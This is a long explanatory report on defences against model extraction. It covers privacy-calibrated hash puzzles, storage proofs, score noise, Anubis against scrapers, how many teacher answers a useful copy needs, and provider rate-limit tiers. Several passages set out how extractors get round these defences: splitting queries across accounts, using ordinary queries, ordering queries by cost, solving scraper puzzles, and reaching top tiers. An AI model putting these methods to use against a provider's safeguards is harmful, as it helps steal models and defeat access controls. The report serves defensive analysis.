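Dziedzic and colleagues used PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) to measure this for a single query. The provider divides its training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. Two of the main experiments used 250 models, and a third used 50. The models vote on the label, and PATE adds random noise to the vote counts and picks the label with the highest noisy count. When nearly all the models agree, the privacy cost is low, because changing one training example can change at most one vote and so has almost no effect on the result. When the vote is close, the privacy cost is high. The provider uses these models only to measure the query, and the customer still gets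 the original model's answer.

Suppose a customer sends a clear picture of a handwritten 7 to a digit classifier with 250 committee members. In this made-up example, 240 vote for 7 and 10 for 1. If $n_i$ is the number of votes for label $i$, $i^*$ is the winner and $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, the probability that noise changes the winner is at most

$$\frac12\sum_{i\ne i^*}\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right),$$

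where erfc is a standard function that falls rapidly towards zero as its argument grows. With $\sigma=10$, as in the digit experiments, the result is practically zero. Now suppose the customer sends a photograph of a teapot, and the votes split 95 for 7, 85 for 1 and 70 for 9. The bound is about 0.28, and the privacy cost is correspondingly high.

The server adds the query's cost to the account's running total and compares that total with what an ordinary user would have accumulated after the same number of queries. It sets the puzzle's target time using the formula $1.0075^x$, where $x$ is the absolute difference between the two totals, so the time doubles with every 93 units of difference. One teapot from an otherwise ordinary account barely slows the puzzles, but thousands of them make the puzzles very slow. Because the difference is absolute, an account that sends only unusually easy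 pictures also gets slower puzzles over time.

The puzzle is a version of HashCash, an anti-spam scheme that uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of unpredictable bits. The server sends a challenge string, and the user's machine tries suffixes until the hash of the challenge plus the suffix begins with $k$ zeros. This takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The server checks the solution with a single hash and releases the label. In the handwritten-digit test, the puzzles added about a thousandth of a second per query for an ordinary user and about two seconds for an extractor that queried with unrelated photographs.

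### What the puzzles cost extractors

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). They ran eight attacks, which differ mainly in where the extractor gets its pictures. Knockoff Nets and CopyCat take photographs from unrelated collections. DataFree generates artificial images, and the Jacobian attack alters a small set of genuine ones. MixMatch uses genuine pictures of the right kind and trains the copy on equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled ones.

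The results for CIFAR10, where the original model was 95.6 percent accurate, show how much depends on the pictures. Times are in seconds.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the resulting copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 65.7% |
| MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 91.7% |
| Jacobian | 9,000 | 148 | 200 | 30.5% |
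| Knockoff Nets | 30,000 | 494 | 86,185 | 87.8% |
| CopyCat | 30,000 | 494 | 86,185 | 78.1% |
| DataFree | 20 million | 322,000 | 2,950,000 | 87.2% |

Dziedzic and colleagues summarise their results as up to 100 times more work for extractors and up to twice as much for ordinary users, but their detailed results for extractors range more widely. Knockoff Nets took about 174 times as long on CIFAR10 and 289 times as long on the digits, while DataFree took only 9 times as long on CIFAR10. Ordinary users waited 3 to 23 percent longer.

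MixMatch is the main problem for this defence. It made the most accurate copy, but its puzzles took about as much work as an ordinary user's because its queries were ordinary. The puzzles are harder for unusual pictures, which an extractor needs only if it has no better ones. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that suitable pictures may be hard to collect. That may be true of medical scans, for example, but it is weak protection for a general-purpose chatbot, since anyone can write ordinary questions.

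They also tested extractors who knew about the puzzles. One chose pictures whose labels were the most predictable, which lowered the privacy cost but usually made the copy worse. Another knew the exact privacy cost of every picture in advance and sent those with the lowest cost first. This gained little with ordinary pictures, whose privacy costs hardly differ, but sometimes worked extremely well with unrelated photographs. In a test on house numbers with a different privacy measure, which compares each query with its nearest training examples, this attack sent 25,000 queries in 254 seconds, while Knockoff Nets took 247,506 seconds. The faster attack's copy was 88.3 percent accurate, against 92.5 percent for Knockoff Nets. A real extractor would have to guess the privacy costs, but the result shows how much time a good guess could save.

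An extractor could weaken such puzzles by splitting its queries across accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that it would still have to solve puzzles on every account, but new accounts start with easy ones. On the digits, 10,000 Knockoff queries put an account about 2,700 units above the ordinary total. If that difference builds up evenly, ten accounts with 1,000 queries each would each be only about 270 units above the ordinary total for that many queries. With an exponential charge, the total work would then fall by far more than a factor of ten.

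Their other suggestion, which they left for future work, is to charge for each query separately, without using account history, so that splitting queries across accounts saves nothing. This would also remove the allowance for an honest user who occasionally sends an unusual query, and MixMatch queries would still incur the ordinary charge.

### Charging money instead

The Knockoff extractor's hundredfold increase in work comes to 86,185 seconds, or about a day on one computer. If a computer costs 5 cents an hour to rent, a figure assumed here for illustration, the puzzles add about 1.20 dollars to the cost of the copy. At that rate, a puzzle would have to run for twelve minutes to add one cent to the cost of an answer. Few customers would wait that long, though many would pay the extra cent.

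Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot suggested the alternative of raising a query's price in proportion to its privacy leakage in a blog post about the method. A surcharge wastes no electricity and doesn't favour people with fast machines, and the provider can set it as high as it likes. They reported no experiment with this pricing. Customers couldn't predict their bills, because the leakage depends on training data that only the provider can see. Anthropic's charge for blocked requests is a similar but cruder measure, based on a classifier's output instead of a leakage estimate.

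### Storage and noise as charges

Fukuda (2023), in *Proof of Spacetime as a Defensive Technique Against Model Extraction Attacks*, tried to reduce the electricity use and the advantage of fast hardware by making users store data for a period determined by the privacy measure. The user's machine generates the data by hashing, stores it, and proves to the server that it still has it. A faster machine doesn't shorten the wait, and an extractor with many accounts needs storage for each.

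Fukuda compared the two methods on a CIFAR10 classifier with 5,000 queries per test. Switching from puzzles to storage cut ordinary users' wait from 9.6 to 6.1 seconds per query and raised the average for two kinds of extractor from 67 to 72 seconds. Electricity use fell by about a quarter for both groups. Of the two extractors, only Knockoff Nets took longer with storage, while CopyCat finished slightly sooner.

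Six seconds is a long wait for the label of a small photograph, but the extractor's electricity cost only about 260 yen at the 31 yen per kilowatt-hour that Fukuda assumed. Fukuda called the storage cost negligible by comparison, which undermines the claim that it would stop an extractor from running many accounts at once.

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes extraction more expensive while keeping the ordinary price per query. The method applies to models that return a score for each possible answer. These scores help train a student model because they show which wrong answers the teacher model rated as plausible. When a detector flags an account, the provider adds random noise to the scores that account receives. To recover the original scores, an extractor has to send the same query repeatedly and average the results, paying for each repeat.

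Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise and $S$ the typical gap between the model's highest and second-highest scores. Wang and colleagues measure the strength of the noise as $v=\sigma^2/S^2$. Averaging $M$ replies with independent noise reduces it to $v/M$. If the extractor can use scores with noise no stronger than $v_{\text{use}}$, it therefore needs

$$M\ge \frac{v}{v_{\text{use}}}$$

queries per input. With $v=1$ and $v_{\text{use}}=1/8$, for example, it needs eight. Wang and colleagues proved that no other way of combining the replies has a smaller worst-case error than the average. In the earlier cost model, the noise multiplies the number of tokens $Q$ by up to $M$, so the provider gets a surcharge without changing its price list.

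They tested the bound on a classifier for 100 kinds of photograph, adding enough noise to cut the teacher's accuracy to about three quarters of its usual level. A student trained on one noisy reply per picture reached 50.0 percent accuracy. With four replies it reached 56.9 percent, and with sixteen 60.4 percent, practically the same as a student trained on clean scores. Matching that student therefore took about sixteen times as many queries, and making a usable copy took four to eight times as many. The provider can also make the noise depend on the input, so that repeating a query returns the same scores. Sixteen repeats then left the student at 50.3 percent, though an extractor could get round this by altering the picture slightly each time.

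The proof covers recovering the scores for one input, not copying a whole model. Training on many different inputs averages out some of the noise even when no input is repeated, so an extractor that will accept a mediocre copy can skip the repeats. In a related test at the same setting, this training recovered roughly 40 percent of the accuracy that the teacher had lost to the noise.

*Caliber* also tests language models. A Qwen2.5-7B teacher returned scores for the options in 12,042 multiple-choice questions, and three smaller Qwen models learned from those scores. With clean scores, the smallest student improved from 44.1 to 51.1 percent. With the strongest noise tested, it reached only 46.4 percent, and the two larger students ended up slightly worse than before training. These results are a better guide than the photograph results to what might happen with a chatbot, but the teacher still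 only chose between a few letters.

All of this depends on a detector flagging the right accounts. At this setting, a customer flagged by mistake would keep about three quarters of the model's accuracy. That is less severe than a ban, but it could be worse if nobody notices that the answers have deteriorated.

### From labels to long answers

These methods would be hard to apply to a model that writes essays or computer programs, because PATE counts votes for a short list of labels. Two correct explanations of the same proof may not share a sentence, so committee members who agree about the mathematics could appear to disagree. Training a committee of 50 small classifiers is feasible, but training 50 large language models on separate parts of the data would be prohibitively expensive. Even in the photograph tests, measuring the privacy loss from 64 house-number queries raised the server's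 time from 0.25 to 2.2 seconds. The classifier's own uncertainty takes almost no time to compute and was a fairly good substitute in those tests.

A more basic objection is that privacy cost may be the wrong measure for language models. It estimates what an answer reveals about individual training examples, but an extractor usually wants to copy a skill. A clear solution to a standard algebra problem may have a low privacy cost, because every committee member would get it right, yet be excellent training material for a student model that can't do algebra. An honest scientist with an obscure question might be charged the most.

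Noise poses a different problem with text, because many chatbots return no scores to add it to and the provider would have to change the words instead. Wang and colleagues note that errors might compound if every token were disturbed, and leave free-form text to future work. An extractor may also have cheaper ways to remove bad answers than asking sixteen times. One who is collecting computer programs, for instance, can run each program and discard those that fail.

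### Puzzles against web scrapers

Since 2025 many websites have used computational puzzles against automated scrapers, often those collecting text to train AI models. The best-known tool is Anubis, an open-source program that gives suspicious visitors a hash puzzle before letting them into a website. At the default difficulty of 4, the hash must begin with four hexadecimal zeros, which takes 65,536 attempts on average. A visitor who solves the puzzle gets a token valid for a week. Anubis doesn't set the difficulty by how much a page reveals, so it tests computational puzzles in general but not the calibration that Dziedzic and colleagues added.

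Operators report large effects. In *Anubis* (2026), on the blog Ramblings of a Tampa engineer, the owner of a small Halo Infinite statistics site describes traffic rising from 50,000 to over 4 million requests a day. In about six hours, Anubis issued some 468,000 challenges, and visitors solved 1,479 (0.3 percent), with an average delay of 367 milliseconds. Server load fell to almost nothing. Duke University's libraries blocked about 90 percent of unwanted traffic and over 4 million requests a day, according to JikGuard's *Fed up with AI scraping your content?*. The Finnish journal platform Journal.fi saw 60 to 70 percent less traffic and had no reports of blocked visitors, according to a staff member in the forum thread *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*.

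Most of the scrapers probably never attempted the puzzle, so this result does not prove that requiring computation deters them. Anubis delivers its puzzle as JavaScript, code that runs in a browser. Duke University Libraries explain that bots tend not to be able to run JavaScript, so a trivial puzzle would have stopped them just as well.

Solving the puzzles costs a scraper very little. In *Anubis*, Ormandy (2025) timed a free cloud computer at about two million hashes a second. Assuming 11,508 sites used Anubis, one for each star the project had on GitHub, Ormandy calculated that a week's access to all of them would take about six minutes of computing and cost approximately nothing. This is possible because one token opens a whole site for a week, the kind of bulk saving Dwork and Naor wanted to rule out.

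The calculation assumes one token per site. In a forum discussion, Symbiote described receiving over a million requests from more than 500,000 addresses, and another commenter replied that such a scraper would need 500,000 tokens. At Ormandy's speed, that would take about 4.3 hours of computing for one site and 50,000 hours for all 11,508. At 5 cents an hour, the scraper would pay about 22 cents for one site or 2,500 dollars for all of them. The extra tokens do raise the bill, but it is still small for a company that trains AI models. *NGCaptcha* (2025), which combines a puzzle with an image test, argues that needing several days of computing for 100,000 puzzles would make large attacks far less feasible, but at the same rental price several days cost only a few dollars.

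Some AI crawlers have since learned to solve the puzzles, as the code-hosting service Codeberg reported in August 2025 (shared on Hacker News as *AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis challenges*). Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code, found bots solving puzzles of difficulty 5 and said that difficulty 6 made the site usable only for extremely patient people.

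Raising the difficulty slows people more than bots because browsers compute hashes slowly. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, put the speed at roughly half a million hashes a second in a browser and 50 million in a purpose-built program. At those speeds, a puzzle of difficulty 6 takes a person's browser about 34 seconds and a scraper's program about a third of a second.

Customers of a model API wouldn't have this disadvantage, since their software could solve the puzzles as fast as an extractor's. But they all use programs to reach the model already, so a provider couldn't count on the JavaScript barrier that stopped most of the web scrapers. It would have to rely on the cost of the computation, and a third of a second of computation would add less than a thousandth of a cent to the cost of each answer.

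## Experiments on how many answers a useful copy needs

Charges and rate limits protect a model only if an extractor needs more answers than it can afford or collect. Researchers have made useful copies from several hundred to several million answers, depending on what the copy had to learn. Most of their experiments show only how many answers they used, which may be far more than they needed. The few that trained copies on different amounts of data are better evidence of how many answers a copy needs.

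### Small predictive models

The first widely known experiments targeted online services that turned a customer's data into a small predictive model. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed that some of these models could be copied almost exactly. One common type, logistic regression, computes a probability $p$ from $d$ input numbers:

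$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b.$$

An extractor who chooses the inputs and sees $p$ knows everything in this equation except the $d$ weights and the constant $b$. Each query gives one equation, so $d+1$ well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all of them. Copying a credit-scoring model with 20 inputs would take 21 answers.

Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit recogniser on Amazon's service with 650 queries in just over a minute. The model had 64 input weights and a constant for each of the ten digits, which makes 650 unknowns, the same as the number of queries. At Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, the copy cost about 7 cents. A query limit low enough to prevent this would have made the service useless to customers.

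Language models have far too many weights for this method, so later extractors aimed for a student that behaves similarly. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) measured how many queries that takes. The teachers were classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google had made freely downloadable, and the students started from BERT too. The queries were text assembled from Wikipedia, some of it gibberish, so the extractor needed no real examples of the task.

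The easiest task was to judge whether a film review was positive. With 6,735 answers the student reached 89.6 percent accuracy, against 93.1 for the teacher. Ten times as many answers, at an estimated cost of 62 dollars, raised that to 91.4 percent, and another tenfold increase added nothing. Finding the answer to a question in a paragraph took more data. The student scored 72.4 with 8,760 answers, 86.1 with 87,599 (about 115 dollars) and 89.4 with ten times that number, while the teacher scored 90.6. The hardest copy to improve was the one that judged whether one sentence followed from another. After 392,702 answers and about 388 dollars it was 77.8 percent accurate, eight points below its teacher, and five times as many answers added only two points.

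If the provider had limited each account to 1,000 queries a day, one account could have collected the data for the smaller film-review copy in a week, but would have needed more than a year for the sentence classifier.

A cheap copy can also be inaccurate. On yes-or-no questions, a copy trained on 9,427 answers, which cost about 5 dollars, was 66.8 percent accurate, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.1 percent. Training on fifty times as many answers, for about 516 dollars, raised accuracy to 72.7 percent, still below the original model's 76.1 percent.

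### What the extractor already knows

One attack needed 20 million artificial pictures to copy a photograph classifier, while another attack on the same classifier needed 8,000 genuine ones. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) concluded that having examples similar to the classifier's training data matters more than any clever method of choosing queries. Extractors who generate inputs at random mostly waste their queries, because those inputs rarely resemble the training data. Shafran and colleagues estimated the chance at one in ten million for a random picture and a classifier of this kind.

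They also compared the costs of extraction and independent development. If an extractor needs $n_{\text{ext}}$ answers, pays $p_{\text{ext}}$ for each and spends $c_{\text{ext}}$ on finding each input, copying is worthwhile only when

$$n_{\text{ext}}(p_{\text{ext}}+c_{\text{ext}})<n_{\text{dev}}(p_{\text{dev}}+c_{\text{dev}}),$$

where the right-hand side is what a developer would pay to collect and label the data itself. Labelling the 60,000 photographs in the CIFAR10 collection would cost about 2,400 dollars, and the photographs themselves are practically free. An extractor with 20 million artificial pictures therefore breaks even only if each answer costs less than 0.012 cents. One with 3,000 genuine pictures can pay up to 80 cents per answer. Almost any price deters the first, and no realistic price deters the second.

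Shafran and colleagues argue that the threat is often exaggerated, because a well-informed extractor uses the teacher model only to label data and spends about as much as the developer did. This argument is weaker for modern language models, because their answers can replace expensive expert writing rather than one-word labels. The point about prior knowledge applies better to these models, since an extractor with a good set of questions can learn more from each answer.

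### Style and ability in the imitation models of 2023

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights trained on 52,000 answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The answers cost less than 500 dollars. In the group's own blind comparison, raters preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. Vicuna's developers trained their model on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, so they needed hardly any queries of their own and no rate limit could have stopped them.

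Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) challenged these results in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained students with up to 13 billion weights on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning showed little or no progress on anything the training data did not cover heavily. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, which raters who didn't check the facts mistook for ability. More imitation data barely improved results on the broad tests, while a larger base model (the student before it sees any of the teacher's answers) improved them much more.

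Gudibande and colleagues found an exception in the same study. When they trained the student on about 6,000 examples of one kind of factual question, it came considerably closer to ChatGPT on a test of that kind of question.

Researchers at Microsoft soon showed that richer answers could teach broader skills. For *Orca* (2023), Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues collected 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4, many with step-by-step explanations. The student model, which had 13 billion weights, matched ChatGPT on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but remained well behind GPT-4. Collecting the GPT-4 answers took about three weeks, partly because of rate limits, even though the team used several access points at once. *Orca* weakens the claim that imitation copies only style, but it used over a hundred times as many answers as *Alpaca*.

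### A thousand worked solutions

The number of answers needed fell sharply once student models could learn from long chains of reasoning. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a student model with 32 billion weights on only 1,000 questions, each with a worked solution from one of Google's Gemini models. The training raised its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, from 8 to 15 out of 30.

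Muennighoff and colleagues chose the 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for their difficulty, variety and quality. A student model trained on 1,000 random examples solved 11 problems. One trained on all 59,000 solved 16, one more than the model trained on the chosen 1,000. With only 30 problems, that difference could easily be chance, so the extra 58,000 examples may have added nothing.

The team made far more than 1,000 queries, however, because it collected Gemini's solutions to all 59,000 questions before choosing 1,000 of them. A second extractor could skip most of those queries because the chosen questions are public. If each solution is 5,000 tokens long, 1,000 solutions come to 5 million tokens, the same as the hobbyist's total in the earlier cost model. One account limited to one million tokens a day could collect them in five days.

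This small number of examples was probably enough because the student had already learned a lot of mathematics in its original training. The solutions taught it to work at length and check its steps. In the terms of the 2023 debate, this is closer to style than to knowledge, but a better style of working produces more correct answers on a mathematics test.

More data may still have helped. TheSequence's *The Sequence Knowledge 898* describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek generated about 800,000 worked solutions with its R1 model in January 2025, filtered them for correctness and readability, and used them to fine-tune open models with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. By DeepSeek's own measurements, the student with 32 billion weights averaged 72.6 percent on the same AIME problems, equivalent to about 22 of the 30. *s1* reached only 15, but it also had a different teacher, so the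 difference cannot all be attributed to the volume of data. DeepSeek also owned its teacher and had no reason to limit the number of answers. An outside extractor collecting as many answers at 5,000 tokens each would have needed 4 billion tokens, or 4,000 accounts for a day under the same limit.

For some narrow skills, an extractor may not need another company's model. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports on models trained for financial reasoning at the AI company CTGT. A model that learned from its own outputs scored as well as one that learned from a more advanced Chinese teacher, so a rate limit on the teacher would not have stopped CTGT from reaching that score.

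### Software agents and full reasoning records

Agents, which carry out a task over many steps, use far more tokens per example. A common test for them is SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real bugs from open-source software. The agent must change the code so that the project's own tests pass.

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), Pan, Wang and colleagues trained a student with 32 billion weights on 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised its score from 7.0 to 20.6 percent. For *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang, Lieret and colleagues trained the same base model on 5,016 runs, mostly by the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and reached 40.2 percent. The newer teacher and different agent software may explain part of the improvement.

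Each agent run consists of many requests, and the agent usually resends the whole history at every step. If a run has 40 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the requests contain $1{,}000\times(1+2+\dots+40)=820{,}000$ tokens. At that size, 5,016 runs would take about 4.1 billion tokens, nearly as many as DeepSeek's 800,000 worked solutions. A cap on tokens therefore restricts this kind of extraction much more than a cap on the number of tasks, unless the provider exempts repeated text.

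A limit of one million tokens a day would also restrict honest programmers, who could do only about one run a day. If the provider allowed 20 runs a day, a single account would need about eight months to collect 5,016 runs, but 100 accounts could do it in less than three days.

The content of each answer matters too. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's distillation defences, that Anthropic tested this by training student models on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on full reasoning records scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised records scored 71.8 percent. The 8.6-point gap equals 43 of the benchmark's 500 faults.

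OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) also stresses the importance of protecting exact reasoning. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that student models given exact reasoning records outperformed those given summaries in OpenAI's test on coding and defensive security work.

Both companies have an interest in showing that their restrictions work, but the result is plausible because a summary leaves out steps that the student could have learned from. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes each answer less useful for training, and an extractor may have to collect more answers to compensate, though the two Anthropic scores don't show how many more. Summaries are still useful training data, since a student that solves 71.8 percent of these faults is good at programming.

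### Stating what the extractor can do

Because these experiments assume such different extractors, Libon and colleagues proposed in June 2026 that every test of a defence state three things about the attacker. They write them as $(Q,D,P)$:

- $Q$, the query budget, is the total number of calls the attacker can make to the teacher.
- $D$, the data budget, is the number of different prompts the attacker has.
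- $P$, the interface profile, describes what the attacker can send, what the provider does to the answer before returning it, and what the attacker receives.

Any work the attacker does on its own computers, such as filtering the answers and training the student model, counts as free because the provider can't control it.

Most earlier tests made one call for each prompt, so $Q$ and $D$ were equal. Libon and colleagues examined a case in which $D$ was 5,231 school mathematics problems. An attacker with a query budget of 20,924 could ask each problem four times, while one with a budget of 1,000 would have to choose the most useful problems. Access controls reduce $Q$ but do not change $D$, so they are weakest against an attacker who has a small set of excellent prompts.

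The interface profile covers what a provider reveals with each answer. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, return summaries of their models' reasoning. Many providers also restrict access to the probability of each token or have stopped returning it. This may do little to hinder extraction. When Krishna and colleagues withheld the probabilities from their student models, accuracy fell by less than one point on all three tasks.

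Libon and colleagues concluded that a defence's success depends on the assumed attacker from tests of a single output defence, with a student model of 3 billion weights. The definitions are still useful despite this narrow evidence. A provider that claims its rate limit prevents extraction should be able to say which ability the limit protects and what value of $Q$ a copy would require.

$Q$ counts calls, which is a weakness for this purpose. A request for a single grade counts the same as a request late in an agent's run, though the second may contain a thousand times as many tokens. Providers often limit and bill by the token, so a budget measured in tokens would be more useful.

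### Narrow and broad copies

The experiments differ too much to compare exactly, but together they show how the number of answers needed depends on the ability being copied. This section gives costs where the researchers reported them or where list prices allow an estimate.

| Experiment | Teacher and student | Answers collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues, digits | Amazon classifier; same type of model | 650 (about 7 cents) | Almost exact copy |
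| Krishna and colleagues, film reviews | BERT; BERT | 6,735 (about 6 dollars) | 89.6%; teacher 93.1% |
| Krishna and colleagues, comparing sentences | BERT; BERT | 392,702 (about 388 dollars) | 77.8%; teacher 85.8% |
| Gudibande and colleagues, one kind of factual question | ChatGPT; up to 13 billion weights | About 6,000 | Much closer to the teacher on that test |
| *Alpaca*, general chat | text-davinci-003; 7 billion weights | 52,000 (under 500 dollars) | Level with the teacher in a blind comparison |
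| *Orca*, broad reasoning | ChatGPT and GPT-4; 13 billion weights | 6 million | Matched ChatGPT on BIG-Bench Hard |
| *s1*, competition mathematics | Gemini; 32 billion weights | 59,000, of which 1,000 used | 15 of 30 problems, up from 8 |
| DeepSeek, worked solutions | R1; 32 billion weights | About 800,000 | 72.6% on the same problems |
| *SWE-smith*, repairing software | Mostly Claude 3.7 Sonnet; 32 billion weights | 5,016 runs of many requests each | 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified |

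Copying a narrow skill may take only a few thousand answers, which an ordinary customer could collect in days, so no usable cap on answers can prevent it. The same is true of competition mathematics if the student model is already strong and the extractor has good questions. Copying broad reasoning and agentic skills took hundreds of thousands of answers or billions of tokens, so a cap forces the extractor to wait or find more accounts.

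Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* supports this distinction from the perspective of model developers. It calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged" because a small amount of data from the leading model can greatly improve a skill that a lab has no full training process for. A determined lab could therefore use a limited number of queries on its weakest skills and develop the rest itself.

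### From small students to frontier training

Most of these students were much smaller than the models that leading labs train, which can bias the results in either direction. Students with 3 billion weights or fewer don't consistently benefit from long worked solutions and sometimes learn more from shorter ones, so an experiment on such a student may understate the value of a large teacher's answers to a serious competitor. The bias can also run the other way, because a student near the frontier can already do most of what the teacher could show it. It can learn only from answers to very hard questions, and those questions are scarce.

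Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that students did best in mathematics when reinforcement learning followed distillation, and that this later training can erase seemingly important differences between students. They tested this combination only on students with up to 3 billion weights. In OpenAI's test, the advantage of exact reasoning remained after a light round of reinforcement learning, but a lab would normally do much more. The gap between Anthropic's two scores may therefore overstate how much a competitor loses when it has only summaries.

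According to natolambert's *How distillation is used today*, a lab that has collected a first set of answers from a frontier model is only at the start of a long process. To match strong Chinese models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, it would still need more data, filtering and extensive reinforcement learning. Someone who extracts 800,000 answers but lacks the staff and computers for that work will not get a frontier model.

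According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, distillation (training on a rival's outputs) mainly helps a lab with less computing power catch up, and the lab needs better algorithms or its own data to overtake the leaders. But catching up may be all an extractor wants if it can then sell a similar model for less.

Just Security notes that the benefit of a campaign is hard to judge from outside and probably varies with the skill being copied, the student's design and the lab's competence. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges, far more than any experiment in the table used, but that doesn't show that a frontier lab needs that many, since an extractor with cheap access has little reason to stop at the minimum.

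## The tiers, checks and charges that providers use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all start new API customers on low limits and raise them as the customer spends money or builds a record. Under the published rules, an account that reaches the top standard tier at OpenAI or Anthropic can buy enough answers to make a broad copy of the model. The stricter controls are newer and apply to who may hold an account and to the model's reasoning.

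### What moves an account up a tier

OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists three paid tiers, which an account reaches automatically once it has bought a total of $5, $100 and $500 of credit, respectively. Google also requires a waiting period: an account must have paid $100 and waited three days since its first payment to reach Tier 2, and $1,000 and thirty days to reach Tier 3. Spending on any Google Cloud service counts, and Google says it may refuse an upgrade in rare cases.

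Anthropic also used to move customers up a tier based on how much they had bought. In October 2025, an earlier version of its *Rate limits* listed four tiers for total purchases of $5, $40, $200 and $400, and customers moved up as soon as they had paid. According to the current version, Anthropic now assigns tiers by usage history and account standing. New accounts may start in an Evaluation tier with limits below the standard ones. Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* says that no deposit or purchase moves a customer up, and that customers can request higher limits once they use half of their current ones. However, an account linked to a Team subscription for its monthly credits goes straight to at least the Build tier.

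The table lists each provider's limits as of the date beside its name. The token and request caps are for OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Google shows its limits for each model only to account holders, but it publishes caps on how fast an account may spend.

| Provider and tier | What the account needs | Monthly spending cap (dollars) | Requests per minute | Speed cap |
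|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| **OpenAI, 24 November 2026** | | | | |
| Free | Supported country | 100 | – | – |
| Build | 5 dollars of credit | 500 | 5,000 | 1 million tokens a minute |
| Launch | 100 dollars of credit | 5,000 | 10,000 | 4 million tokens a minute |
| Grow | 500 dollars of credit | 200,000 | 15,000 | 40 million tokens a minute |
| **Anthropic, 24 November 2026** | | | | |
| Evaluation | New or little-used account | – | Below Start | Below Start |
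| Start | Usage history and standing | 500 | 4,000 | 500,000 tokens in and 100,000 out a minute |
| Build | Usage history and standing | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 million in and 300,000 out |
| Scale | Usage history and standing | 200,000 | 13,000 | 4 million in and 800,000 out |
| Custom | Agreement with sales staff | None | Negotiated | Negotiated |
| **Google, 27 July 2026** | | | | |
| Free | Active project | – | – | – |
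| Tier 1 | Linked billing account | 250 | – | 10 dollars per ten minutes |
| Tier 2 | 100 dollars and 3 days | 2,000 | – | 200 dollars per ten minutes |
| Tier 3 | 1,000 dollars and 30 days | 20,000 to over 100,000 | – | 200 dollars per ten minutes |

None of the three counts each API key separately, so an extractor gains nothing by creating more keys. Google applies its token limits to each project, and a customer can have several projects. But the monthly spending cap covers the whole billing account, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*.

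### How much the caps allow

In the lower tiers, the spending cap limits output much more than the speed cap does. At the 15 dollars per million tokens assumed in the earlier cost model, 500 dollars buys about 33 million tokens. An Anthropic account in the Start tier could generate that many in under six hours and would then have to stop until the next month. That averages about one million tokens a day over the month, which happens to be the limit the cost model assumed.

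The hobbyist in that model needs 75 dollars' worth of tokens, which is well within the limits of any paid tier. The start-up needs 1,500 dollars' worth. To finish within a month, it would need three Start accounts at Anthropic, six Tier 1 accounts at Google or one Launch account at OpenAI.

To buy its 10 billion tokens for 150,000 dollars, the well-funded lab would need 300 accounts in the lowest paid tier at OpenAI or Anthropic, but only one in the Grow or Scale tier. Reaching Grow costs the lab nothing extra, because the 500 dollars of credit pays for tokens it wants anyway.

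OpenAI also limits how quickly traffic may grow. As a rule of thumb, it tells customers who have reached one million input tokens a minute to increase by no more than 50 percent every fifteen minutes. At that rate, an account would go from one million to 40 million tokens a minute in two and a half hours, and could collect all 10 billion tokens in about six hours. This limit protects OpenAI's servers from sudden surges but would hardly delay an extractor who switches to a newly released model, as MiniMax did.

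The top-tier caps therefore can't be the main reason extractors run thousands of accounts. More likely reasons are that new accounts start with low limits, that one account with such heavy traffic is conspicuous, that providers close accounts, and that some extractors aren't allowed to have an account.

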